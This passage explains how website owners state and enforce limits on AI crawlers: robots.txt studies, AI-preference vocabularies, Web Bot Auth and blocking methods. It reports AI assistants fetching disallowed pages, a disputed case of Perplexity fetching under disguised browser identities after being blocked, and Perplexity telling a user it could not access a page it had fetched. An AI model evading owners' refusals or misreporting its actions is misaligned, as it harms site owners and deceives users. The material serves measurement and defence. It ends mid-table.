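A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published its final report on the protocol in February 2022. The group said it would now concentrate on persuading the European Commission, publishers and companies that mine data (W3C, *The final report has been released*, 2022). Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol objected the same day that the report was not a formal standard, and he did not see how the group could reasonably ask anyone to implement it (Rosenthol, 2022).

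Publishers that have adopted the protocol include *Les Echos*, *Le Parisien*, *Ouest-France* and Radio France, as well as the publishing platforms HighWire and Cairn.info, according to Lumar. They use it to reserve their own rights, but this does not commit any AI developer to look for the reservation.

### What site owners actually write

In 2024, before most of these schemes existed, Shayne Longpre and colleagues published an audit of robots.txt files and terms of service at about 14,000 web domains whose pages were in widely used training datasets. Restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, and sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'. They also found that some sites' terms of service contradicted their robots.txt files.

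News publishers went further over the following year. *Is Misinformation More Open?* tracked the change using Internet Archive copies of robots.txt files. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. By May 2025, nearly 60% did. Sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check classed as sources of misinformation hardly reacted. In the researchers' own count, only 9.1% of them disallowed any AI crawler.

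Most publishers also refuse AI crawlers completely, although robots.txt would let them close only part of a site, such as its archive or its exclusive articles. When a reputable site named an AI crawler in the file, it closed the whole site to that crawler 98.4% of the time.

Startups use it in the opposite way. In October 2026, 98 of the 569 sites named GPTBot, but only 11 blocked it from any of the main pages tested, so at least 87 sites named the crawler and left those pages open to it. These companies publish marketing and documentation that they want AI systems to read. Fifteen sites blocked at least one training crawler but allowed every AI search crawler, the distinction that separate crawler names were meant to make possible. Results from young companies in one startup directory are weak evidence about the rest of the web, but they show how much site owners' interests differ.

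### What obedient crawlers can still collect

If reputable news sites block crawlers and misinformation sites don't, a crawler that obeys robots.txt collects a worse sample of the news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 17% of the total. More than half of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed GPTBot, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. As a rough estimate, that leaves GPTBot with at most about 1,700 reputable sites and at least 645 misinformation sites, which raises the misinformation share to at least 27%.

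This does not mean that 27% of a model's news data would be false. The researchers chose their sites from a ratings list, and the calculation gives a small blog and a national newspaper equal weight. Developers can also filter out unreliable sites or license articles from reliable ones. The researchers concede that it is hard to isolate any one source's influence on a model.

The difference between the two groups may also reflect resources more than honesty, though the reason doesn't change what a crawler can collect. Reputable sites are more often popular ones, whose owners have staff to maintain a robots.txt file and content worth licensing.

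Some developers lose more than others. A large company can pay a newspaper for its articles, and a scraper that ignores robots.txt still gets everything. Developers that obey the rules and can't afford licences have the poorest choice of data. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites also restricted CCBot, which reduces what academic researchers and small companies can get from Common Crawl.

Coverage of recent events probably suffers most. Older collections still contain articles that newspapers published before they closed their sites to crawlers, so the gap grows with each year of new reporting. Companies' descriptions of their own products, meanwhile, remain freely available. Stating preferences about use could reduce this problem. A newspaper that objected only to training could still admit crawlers for search, if it trusted their operators not to use its articles for training.

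### Mistakes that cancel the owner's terms

An owner can choose sensible terms and still fail to state them. Even a sample file in Lumar's documentation, which passes the company's own checks, has a gap of this kind. Reduced to the rules that matter here, it works like this:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: ai-train=no

User-agent: GPTBot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, follows only its own group. If OpenAI began to read Content Signals group by group, GPTBot would find no refusal of training in this file, so the owner would have to repeat the "Content-Signal" line under GPTBot.

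The new vocabularies are also easy to confuse, because AIPREF uses `train-ai=n` and Content Signals uses `ai-train=no`. Software that follows the AIPREF drafts ignores labels it does not know, without reporting an error, so an owner who mixes them up and writes `Content-Usage: ai-train=no` has stated no preference. Using capital letters is a worse mistake, because `Train-AI=n` makes the whole line unreadable.

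The effect of contradictory instructions depends on where they appear. When two `Content-Usage` lines for the same path conflict, the refusal applies, whereas a tie between `Allow` and `Disallow` lets the crawler in. If a single line contains the contradiction, as in `train-ai=n, train-ai=y`, only the last value counts, so the owner has permitted training.

Some robots.txt files still name "anthropic-ai", which Anthropic's current crawlers do not use. A file that lists only that name leaves ClaudeBot free to fetch everything. Similarly, a rule for the misspelled "GPT-Bot" does not block GPTBot. Of the 496 startup sites that returned something at the robots.txt address, 11 returned an ordinary web page, which contains no rules and so admits every crawler.

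Robots.txt can also allow crawlers that the server blocks. About 17% of the reputable news sites blocked requests that carried the names ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, but slightly more than half of those sites had no matching rule in robots.txt. A crawler that follows robots.txt can detect such a block only when its request fails.

Many people who publish online cannot edit robots.txt, because whoever controls the root of the site controls the file. An illustrator with a page on a large portfolio platform shares one robots.txt with every other user, and the platform that writes it may block or admit AI crawlers against her wishes. Members of the AIPREF group raised this problem in November 2025, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), and asked for clarity about who is stating a preference when a service such as WordPress declares it for its users. The current draft specifies only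 that a preference in robots.txt comes from the server. The illustrator could state her own terms in a tag inside the page, but only if the platform let her edit the page's code.

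## Checking whether crawlers obey

An owner can avoid all of these mistakes and still not know whether crawlers follow the file. Published estimates of the share of requests that go to forbidden pages range from 1.5% to 30%. A single bypass (a request for a page that robots.txt asks that crawler not to fetch) is easy to find in a server log if the crawler gives its real name. Calculating a bypass rate is harder, because the result depends on which crawlers and sites the researcher includes and what the researcher divides the number of bypasses by.

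### Four versions of one robots.txt file

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues describe an experiment they ran at Duke University. Every two weeks, starting in January 2025, they changed the robots.txt of one university site that many bots visited.

The first version was the site's usual robots.txt, which disallowed only two error pages and a secure area. The second specified a 30-second wait between requests for every crawler. The third disallowed everything except one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. At the university's request, the third and fourth versions exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot. The site received more than 110,000 visits under each version.

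On a scale from 0 to 1, bots averaged 0.618 for keeping the delay, 0.314 for the partial ban and 0.261 for the full ban. Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. Individual AI crawlers varied a great deal:

| Crawler | Operator | 30-second delay | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
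| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Applebot | Apple | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |

Each column measures something different. For the delay, the researchers grouped requests by network, IP address and user agent, then calculated the share of gaps between requests within these groups that lasted at least 30 seconds. The partial-ban score is the share of a bot's requests that went to the open directory or robots.txt. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt count as obedient, so GPTBot's 1.000 means that it requested only that file.

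A bot can score high without changing its behaviour, so Kim and colleagues also compared each score with the same bot's behaviour under the first version. PerplexityBot and Applebot were already slow visitors. They kept the delay most of the time, but no more often than before the file requested it. GPTBot scored lower than either, but it was the only one of the six that kept the delay significantly more often after the request. ClaudeBot showed no significant change, although Anthropic says its crawlers support crawl-delay.

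The crawlers differed more clearly in their responses to the full and partial bans. GPTBot and ClaudeBot responded to both, ChatGPT-User only to the full ban, and PerplexityBot only to the partial one. Applebot and Bytespider obeyed neither, and Bytespider's requests moved further away from the permitted directory during the partial ban.

### Where the Duke scores mislead

The delay score is the weakest because the researchers counted a bot's only request from an IP address as obeying the delay. A scraper that sent 100 requests in a minute, each from a different address, would score a perfect 1.000.

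Nine of the 34 bots in the delay test never fetched robots.txt, and neither did 15 of the 47 in each of the two ban tests. Slack's image fetcher didn't read the file but still kept to the delay 98% of the time. It may have done so by chance, or its operator may have had a copy of the file from elsewhere, so its score shows little about obedience.

The full-ban score also depends on how often a bot reads robots.txt. A bot that fetches ten forbidden pages scores 0.5 if it reads the file ten times, but 0.09 if it reads it once. A bot that obeys by staying away altogether has no score, because the researchers left out bots with fewer than five requests.

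A crawler that is slow to reread robots.txt after a change can appear to be ignoring it. Suppose a crawler makes 100 requests for newly closed pages on the first day, before it reads the new file, and then 44 permitted requests over the remaining 13 days. Its score is 44/144, or 0.306, almost exactly GPTBot's result under the partial ban. I don't know whether this happened, but the two-week total can't rule it out. Such delays are common. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants' fetchers and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week, although under the standard they should not rely on a copy for more than about a day.

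The overall averages need even more care because they give more weight to bots that make more requests. Search engine crawlers and a mixed group labelled "other" made almost 60% of the requests under the full ban, so they largely determine the 0.261 average. Applying the same weighting to only the study's three categories of AI bots gives roughly 0.78 for the delay, 0.32 for the partial ban and 0.72 for the full ban. AI bots that identified themselves therefore complied poorly with the partial ban but fairly well with the full one, rather than obeying less and less as the rules grew stricter.

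The exempt crawlers may also have lowered the search engine average. The five search engine crawlers listed individually in the study each scored at least 0.363 under the full ban, but the category averaged 0.186, so unlisted crawlers must have lowered the average. If Googlebot and Bingbot were among them, the average counts allowed visits as disobedience.

The experiment also had no comparison site with an unchanged robots.txt file. If a company started a large crawl in the same two weeks as the full ban, the ban would seem to have failed.

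### Websites built for the test

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago set up two new websites that banned crawlers from the start, so the results did not depend on how quickly crawlers noticed a change to robots.txt. One site's robots.txt banned every crawler with an asterisk, and the other's banned AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to the sites from their own web pages and logged crawler visits between September 2024 and March 2025.

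Nine AI crawlers visited. Seven read robots.txt and stayed out: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider read the file and ignored it, but its operator, ByteDance, had never promised to obey it. ChatGPT-User came once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT to visit. Of the seven crawlers whose operators had promised to obey, all but ChatGPT-User did.

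In November 2024 the team also asked assistants to open the banned pages. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant requested robots.txt first and then didn't open the pages. The researchers also tried the 5,000 most popular apps that other companies offered inside ChatGPT, and traced their page requests to 23 separate crawlers. Only one obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. The other two had a bug or skipped the file most of the time. A ChatGPT user might not notice whether ChatGPT's own fetcher or another company's app opened a page.

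The two university studies contradict each other on only one crawler, Applebot, probably because their robots.txt files were worded differently. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows Googlebot's rules if a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Duke's two bans allowed Googlebot by name, so Applebot could treat the whole site as open. One of the San Diego and Chicago files named no crawler and the other named Applebot, so this rule didn't apply to either. A site owner who allows Googlebot by name has to name Applebot too to keep it out.

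The purpose-built sites give a cleaner test than Duke's, but one that is easier to pass, because they held only a little text and a few images and a company gave up nothing by obeying. Fewer than half of the crawlers on the researchers' list ever visited, so the study doesn't show whether the rest obey.

### Twelve assistants and one forbidden page each

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a simple 2026 test that a site owner could copy. On a small site they ran, the testers made two secret pages for each of twelve assistants, one allowed by robots.txt and one disallowed. Nothing linked to these pages, so only the assistant given a page's address could request it. Each page contained its own reference number. The testers pasted each address into the assistant's chat, asked for a summary and the number, and read the server log.

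ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the forbidden page. The other nine did: Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi.

The secret addresses let the testers identify requests that an ordinary log analysis would miss. The request for Copilot's page came from Diffbot, a scraping company, and looked like normal Chrome traffic. The testers could link it to Copilot only because they had given that address to nobody else. Several other assistants also used browser user agents. The testers couldn't rely on the assistants' own accounts instead of the log, since Perplexity fetched a page and then told the user that it couldn't access it.

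Still, the "three of twelve" result comes from testing each assistant on a single forbidden page. An assistant that fetched such pages half the time would have a 50% chance of passing, but only a 1 in 32 chance if tested on five pages. Pasting the address into the chat also gives the operator its best argument that the fetch is a person's visit. The result doesn't show how the same companies' training crawlers behave, or that robots.txt fails against three quarters of AI traffic.

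OpenAI's and Perplexity's assistants both passed, though neither company promises that its fetchers will obey robots.txt. The fetchers either obeyed it anyway that day or stayed away for some other reason.

Any claim about whether ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt needs a date, because its behavior has changed. In late 2024 it requested the file and obeyed it. Under Duke's full ban in early 2025, it requested only that file. OpenAI dropped its promise to obey in December 2025, and in Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests the fetcher never requested the file. It could still avoid a forbidden page if OpenAI checked a copy fetched by another of its crawlers, which would fit both 2026 results.

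### What TollBit and Known Agents count

The highest and most quoted bypass rates come from TollBit (2025), which reported that 3.3% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the rate was 30% by the fourth quarter of 2025, and that 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes came from sites that had explicitly disallowed it.

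TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address, whatever the operator's policy. This is the right definition for a publisher that wants to know whether its rule kept a bot out. But the 30% figure overstates the share of requests that broke a promise, because some of the operators had never promised to obey robots.txt.

The rise also has more than one possible cause. Fetchers, whose operators most often claim an exemption, made up more of the traffic by the end of 2025. If training crawlers bypassed the file in 3% of their requests and fetchers in 23%, the combined rate would be 13% with equal numbers of requests. After the 15% fall in training crawls and the 33% rise in live fetches described earlier, it would be about 15%, even if no bot behaved differently. The changing mix could therefore explain some of the increase, but far from all of it. New bans don't seem to explain the rest,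 since TollBit described the growth in disallow rules as modest in the second quarter, when most publishers had already named the best-known bots. That leaves worse behaviour, a change in which publishers TollBit monitors, or both.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites. It adds that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them. These figures use different units from the earlier series, so comparing the 15% with the earlier 30% does not show an improvement.

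Europe may not be typical either. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* says that bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often on the median European site as on the median North American one. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in TollBit's sample were European. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome did not find the same regional gap in the amount of scraping, and one researcher suggested that TollBit's mix of customers might explain the gap.

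Comparisons between bots have a similar weakness, because a bot can't bypass robots.txt on a site that doesn't disallow it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. As PPC Land points out, a low bypass count for a newer bot may only show that few site owners have heard of it.

Known Agents reports almost the opposite of TollBit, finding that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time on its customers' sites. That figure covers all bots, including search engines, marketing tools and uptime checkers, and only 28% of the bot traffic on those sites relates to AI.

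### How both figures can be true

Suppose a crawler makes 1,000 requests in a week to 20 websites. Five of the sites ban it completely. It stays out of three of these and fetches a total of 15 pages from the other two. In the week before the bans, it had made 250 requests to the five sites.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of its requests obeyed robots.txt? | 985 of 1,000 | 98.5% |
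| On what share of the sites that ban it did it bypass the file? | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| How much did the bans reduce its requests to those sites? | From 250 to 15 | 94% |

A company that sells robots.txt files could advertise the first result and one that sells blocking could advertise the second, even though both results describe the same crawler in the same week. The third is usually the most useful to a site owner because it shows what the ban achieved, but it requires a record from before the ban.

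The first measure overstates compliance because it includes requests that couldn't have broken any rule. Three other sites in the Duke study disallowed only error pages and a secure area, and every bot obeyed. A crawler that never read robots.txt would probably have done the same, since it had little reason to request those pages.

TollBit's 30% is also a share of requests, so counting by site can't fully explain the gap between it and Known Agents' 1.5%. The rest may come from which bots and publishers each company covers. AI bots make 28% of all bot requests, so if they were responsible for every bypass Known Agents saw, their bypass rate would be about 5.4%.

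TollBit's publishers also ban AI crawlers far more often than most sites do. In June 2025, 73% of the sites in its sample disallowed GPTBot. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found that 16.8% of the popular sites whose robots.txt it could retrieve disallowed it in November 2026. A crawler that ignored the file and spread its requests evenly would run into about 4.3 times as many bans at TollBit's publishers as at those popular sites. Multiplying 5.4% by 4.3 gives 23%, well within the range TollBit reported during 2025.

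This calculation is rough. It attributes every bypass to AI bots, treats the bans on GPTBot as typical, and assumes that Known Agents' customers write rules like those of other popular sites. But it shows that both companies' counts could be right. A news publisher can expect results closer to TollBit's figure, while the owner of a site that bans almost nothing will probably see something like Known Agents'.

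Each company's number suits its business. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, and it has partnerships with several firms that block bots, including DataDome and HUMAN. Its customers have more reason to pay if bots ignore robots.txt. It also wants a law requiring automated agents to identify themselves. Known Agents sells a service that keeps robots.txt files up to date, which would be of little use if bots ignored them. The universities had no such product to sell, which is a reason to give their results more weight, but they tested only three websites in total and their data is more than a year and a half old.

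### A test that a site can run

An owner doesn't need any of these averages to find out what happens on one site. The logs described earlier are enough for crawlers that identify themselves, and the test takes about a month:

1. Request robots.txt from outside the site's own network, using the crawler's user agent. Make sure the server returns the actual file, run the file through a parser such as the free one from Google that the Duke team used, and save a dated copy.
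2. Choose two similar sections, such as the news archives for 2018 and 2019. For two weeks, count each crawler's requests to both.
3. Disallow one section. Leave out at least the first day afterwards, because crawlers may still be using an old copy of the file. OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust.
4. Count again for two weeks. Record requests for robots.txt as well, and check IP addresses so that impostors don't end up in the totals.

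The first step matters because some firewalls refuse to give bots robots.txt. If the refusal carries an error code in the 400s, the crawler may fetch anything on the site, so what looks like a violation is allowed. AnswerIndex initially counted 715 sites that refused its request for the file as banning every crawler. Correcting this mistake cut its estimate of the share of sites that block OAI-SearchBot from 16.2% to 6.7%.

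The open section shows how the crawler's activity would have changed without the ban. Let D₀ and D₁ be its requests to the closed section before and after the change, and O₀ and O₁ its requests to the open one. Without the ban, the closed section could have expected D₀ × O₁/O₀ requests, so the share that the ban prevented is

1 − D₁ / (D₀ × O₁/O₀)

Suppose a crawler requested 400 pages from the 2018 archive and 500 from the 2019 archive. After the owner bans crawling of the 2018 archive, it requests 24 pages there and 600 from 2019. Requests for 2019 pages rose 20%, so the owner could have expected 480 requests for 2018 pages, and the ban prevented 95% of them. If the crawler redirected requests from 2018 to 2019, the expected number would be lower. At worst, it would still have been 400, and the ban prevented 94%.

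The timing of each of the 24 remaining requests can help explain them. If they all came on the second day, the crawler was probably slow to read the file. If they came at a steady rate of about two a day, the crawler may be ignoring the rule for some pages, or another program may be using its name. The log should also keep requests for robots.txt, because they show whether the crawler had read the rules before it fetched closed pages.

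The owner should test each kind of crawler separately, because OpenAI's training crawler can obey robots.txt while its live fetcher doesn't. Obedience is also hard to judge when a crawler rarely visits. If it used to visit the closed section twice a month, two weeks without a visit is only weak evidence that it now obeys.

Analytics services can count some robots.txt bypasses for website owners. TollBit gives websites a free report, and Microsoft added a similar feature to its Clarity analytics in June 2026, according to PPC Land. Owners still have to find out what a service counts as a bypass and whether it recognises the bots they want to check.

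Testing assistants requires the secret-page method, because a fetcher may never visit an archive unless someone asks about it. The owner can repeat Search Engine World's test with several pairs of pages per assistant. The owner should also ask ordinary questions that the assistant could answer from the site, because pasting an address only shows what happens when a user chooses the page.

Each test should use a new page, because assistants keep copies. TollBit showed this in 2025 using pages that displayed a different code every second. When asked for the current code, ChatGPT could give one up to about 30 minutes old, and Gemini could give one 15 minutes old. Claude fetched the page once and was still giving the same code when the test ended 16 days later. A site owner who reused a page would see no new request in the log and might wrongly conclude that the assistant had obeyed a ban.

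### What no log can show

A log records requests for a page, but not what happens to the page afterwards. If OAI-SearchBot fetches an article that the owner allows for search only, the log entry looks the same whether OpenAI deletes the text, indexes it or trains a model on it. Liu and colleagues note that neither users nor site owners can verify companies' claims that they don't train on pages collected for search. A perfect score in the archive test therefore shows that a crawler stayed out of the 2018 pages, but its operator could still have broken a promise about how it would use the 2019 pages.

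Bypass rates also leave out most of the visitors who had the best reason to hide. Only 42% of the visits in Duke's wider set of 36 websites came from bots the researchers could recognise by name. The rest came from people and undeclared bots, in unknown proportions. If a company replaces its declared crawler with a disguised one on sites that ban it, its measured obedience improves. TollBit suspected something like this when requests from Perplexity's declared bots fell by 19% in a quarter, but it had no proof.

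A log also can't show who buys a page from a scraper. The testers discovered Copilot's use of Diffbot only because they had planted an address and were waiting for someone to use it. A site owner can put a unique invented phrase on a disallowed page and later ask assistants about it. If an assistant repeats the phrase, its operator obtained the text, perhaps from a supplier or from another site's copy. The operator may still have the page even if the assistant doesn't repeat the phrase.

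## Identifying, slowing and refusing crawlers

A site owner can still block a crawler that ignores robots.txt by refusing its requests at the server or the CDN. This requires recognising the requests, which is easy if the crawler sends its real name and hard if it doesn't. Owners who admit only a few crawlers have a similar problem, because other programs can use the permitted names.

### Checking a crawler's name and address

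Gary Illyes, the Google engineer who works on the AIPREF drafts, said in October 2026 that he would need "probably 30 seconds" to set up a script that looks like Googlebot. The script only has to send Googlebot's user agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says* that many sites let Googlebot through, so impostors have good reason to use its name. Software may also give a misleading name for innocent reasons. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an AI agent may run on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

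An IP address is much harder to fake, because the server sends its reply to that address. A program that faked one of Google's addresses would never receive the page. The address ranges that Google, Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI publish for their crawlers are therefore a useful check.

A site can also verify a crawler's identity with reverse DNS. DNS translates names such as example.org into IP addresses, and a reverse lookup returns a name for a given address. For a genuine Googlebot request, the name ends in googlebot.com. Anyone who controls an address can give it a false name, so the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. An impostor fails this second lookup because Google controls the records for googlebot.com.

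Address checks suit large companies better than small ones. A start-up usually rents its servers from a cloud company, so it shares address ranges with other customers, and its own addresses may change. Meunier and Major add that a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up, and may carry a bad reputation from earlier use.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth identifies a crawler by a digital signature instead of an address. The operator has a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and signs requests with it. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. The process has four steps:

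1. The operator publishes its public key at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. The crawler signs each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the location of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and stores the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rule for that operator, which may be to admit, slow down or refuse the crawler.

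A signed request carries three extra headers:

```
GET /news/article-1 HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.org
Signature-Agent: bot="https://crawler.example.com"
Signature-Input: bot=("@authority" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="bot");created=1796428800;
  expires=1796428860;keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: bot=:...:
```

"@authority" stands for www.example.org. Because the signature covers that name, the site's owner cannot reuse the signature to pose as the crawler on another site. Someone who copied the request could resend it to the same site until the signature expired, here after 60 seconds. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. Signing the path is optional, but if the path is left unsigned, a copied signature would work for every page on the site.

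If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its domain, but sites that have stored a copy of the public key may keep accepting the thief's requests until that copy expires.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that location, but not that the operator is honest or will delete the page after use. A scraper can register a domain, sign every request correctly, and move to a new domain when sites block the old one. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and describe the protocol as a tool for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A missing signature proves very little, since people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Web Bot Auth can therefore make an allowlist reliable, but it does not help a site find crawlers that pretend to be people.

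### Who signs requests in late 2026

Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025, and the draft's two editors work for Cloudflare and Google. The IETF approved a working group that October. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page shows that the group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026, but the group did not adopt its first draft until 1 September.

Companies began using the protocol long before that. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, among those that sign their requests. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, but its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user agents as well. Around 12 October 2026, Meta began to sign a small number of requests from its Muse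 assistant and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler. Meta did not announce the change, and a researcher at DataDome noticed it, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's AWS can check signatures for their customers. Most known signers are agents that act for users, so a site must still check IP addresses to recognise most training crawlers.

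### The dispute over Perplexity's undeclared requests

The best-known accusation of disguised crawling came from Cloudflare in August 2025. Some of its customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages even though they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, at the firewall.

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity obeys these directives. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers at the firewall. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the domains' content when asked. Cloudflare reported that after a block, requests arrived with the user agent of Chrome on a Mac, from addresses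 outside Perplexity's published ranges. It attributed 3 to 6 million such requests a day to Perplexity, in addition to 20 to 25 million declared ones. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many clients. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. That is at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower figure. Perplexity also argued that its assistant loads pages only to answer users' questions and does not train models on them, so Cloudflare should not treat the assistant as a crawler.

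Perplexity may be right about the volume. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to attribute the disguised traffic to Perplexity, and outsiders cannot check that attribution. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* also points out that Cloudflare has "a commercial interest in bot management". Cloudflare's tests began with a user's question, so they are not evidence of bulk crawling.

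But Perplexity did not explain in its reply how it could describe pages on domains that had refused it. A few requests through BrowserBase would have been enough, and they would still have bypassed the owner's refusal. Perplexity can reasonably argue that robots.txt does not cover a fetch made for a user, but it is harder to argue that a firewall block aimed at Perplexity-User leaves the company free to fetch the page under another name.

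Signatures could settle part of such a dispute. The Web Bot Auth draft lets an agent and the cloud browser it uses each sign the same request, so a site could see that both had taken part. It does not yet cover delegation, so the signatures would not show that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) is an attempt to start work on this problem because more and more agents reach sites through intermediaries.

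### What each method of refusal costs

Most scrapers that hide their identity have no reason to sign anything. Some route their traffic through home internet connections, so the requests come from ordinary household IP addresses. A site then has to slow or refuse traffic without knowing who sent it.

| Method | Main cost to the site | What still gets through | Who else it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
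| Rate limit per address | Very little | Crawlers with many addresses | Offices and schools that share one address |
| Address or country block | Staff time to update lists | Crawlers that change address | Everyone else in that range or country |
| CDN filter | Fees, or dependence on the CDN | Bots that the filter mistakes for people | People whom it mistakes for bots |
| Puzzle for people to solve | Annoyed readers | Software that can solve it | People who cannot see or understand it |
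| Proof of work | A small program on the server | Crawlers that do the calculation | Readers with old devices or no JavaScript |
| Trap pages | Setup and some bandwidth | Crawlers that avoid the hidden links | Harmless tools that follow every link |

Rate limits work well on crawlers that keep one address or give their real name. The server can answer excess requests with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and a well-behaved crawler slows down. Rate limits fail when the requests are spread across many addresses. *Aggressive crawler bots* (Yuyun W, 2025) reports that a research data repository received 1,535 requests in ten minutes, each from a different address. This traffic overloaded the system, though it averaged only about 2.6 requests a second. Any per-address limit that lets a person open one page would have allowed every request.

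The University of North Carolina's libraries looked for a pattern in the searches instead. Their *Library IT vs. the AI bots* explains that each query in the flood of searches for Finnish music was unique, because the bots kept combining different options from the catalogue's menus. Trusting familiar networks would not have been enough either, because some of the disruptive traffic came from hosts that had behaved well before, including Google and Microsoft (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025).

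Blocking whole countries is a cruder method. One library system closed its catalogue to everyone outside the United States and Canada, but its administrator, Jon, was still asking other libraries for help with bots. Blocking narrower ranges of addresses takes more work. LibLynx, which manages access for about 30 scholarly publishers, reported in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) that it had recently spent several hours identifying and blocking one botnet, and called the job a game of whack-a-mole.

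CDN filters appeal to libraries in large part because a CDN sees the same crawler on many sites, which gives it information that one site lacks. By mid-2025, the library host ByWater Solutions had put 95% of the libraries that use its Aspen catalogue software and 60% of those on its Koha system behind Cloudflare, according to *Cloudflare Protection for Sierra ILS*. In a test by the repository vendor discoverygarden, a challenge page on the site's own server halved the traffic reaching the site. A cloud firewall cut traffic by more in a similar test.

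A trap page is one that people have no reason to open. The owner disallows it in robots.txt and hides the link to it from readers, so a program that requests it has probably ignored the file. Illyes runs trap websites to catch programs that impersonate Googlebot. Other traps lead the crawler into an endless maze of generated pages, a deliberate version of the "black holes" that Koster warned about in 1995. Cloudflare has offered one called AI Labyrinth since March 2025.

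Traps provide good evidence about a request, but it is hardly worth blocking an address that a scraper abandons after three or four uses. A maze also has to use few server resources, because a database query for each page would add load with every step the crawler takes. Blind visitors may follow the links into a maze unless the site hides those links from screen readers as well as from view.

### The arithmetic of proof of work

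A proof-of-work page makes the visitor's device do a calculation before the site shows its content. The best-known is Anubis, a free program by Xe Iaso that runs on a site's own server. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a code that looks random. Anubis sends the browser a piece of text, and the browser has to find a number that, when added to the text, gives a code beginning with a set number of zeros. The browser can find this number only by trying one after another, while the server can check the answer with a single calculation. The server then gives the browser a pass that lasts a week by default.

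Each character of the code has 16 possible values, so a code begins with d zeros once in 16^d tries on average. If a device makes h tries per second, the average delay is

16^d / h

The default is four zeros, or 65,536 tries. In *Anubis*, Ormandy measured about 2.1 million tries a second on a small cloud server that Google offers free. At that speed, one challenge takes about 0.03 seconds. A crawler that solved a new challenge for each of a million pages would need 8.7 hours of processor time, which costs 43 cents at the earlier price of five cents per core-hour. If it kept its pass, it could fetch a million pages from one site in a week after solving one challenge.

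An old phone might manage 20,000 tries a second, a speed chosen here for illustration. Its owner would wait 3.3 seconds on average, and about ten seconds or more on one visit in twenty, because the number of tries depends on luck. Making the challenge harder affects the phone and the crawler by the same factor:

| Zeros required | Average tries | Crawler's cost for a million challenges | Average wait on the old phone |
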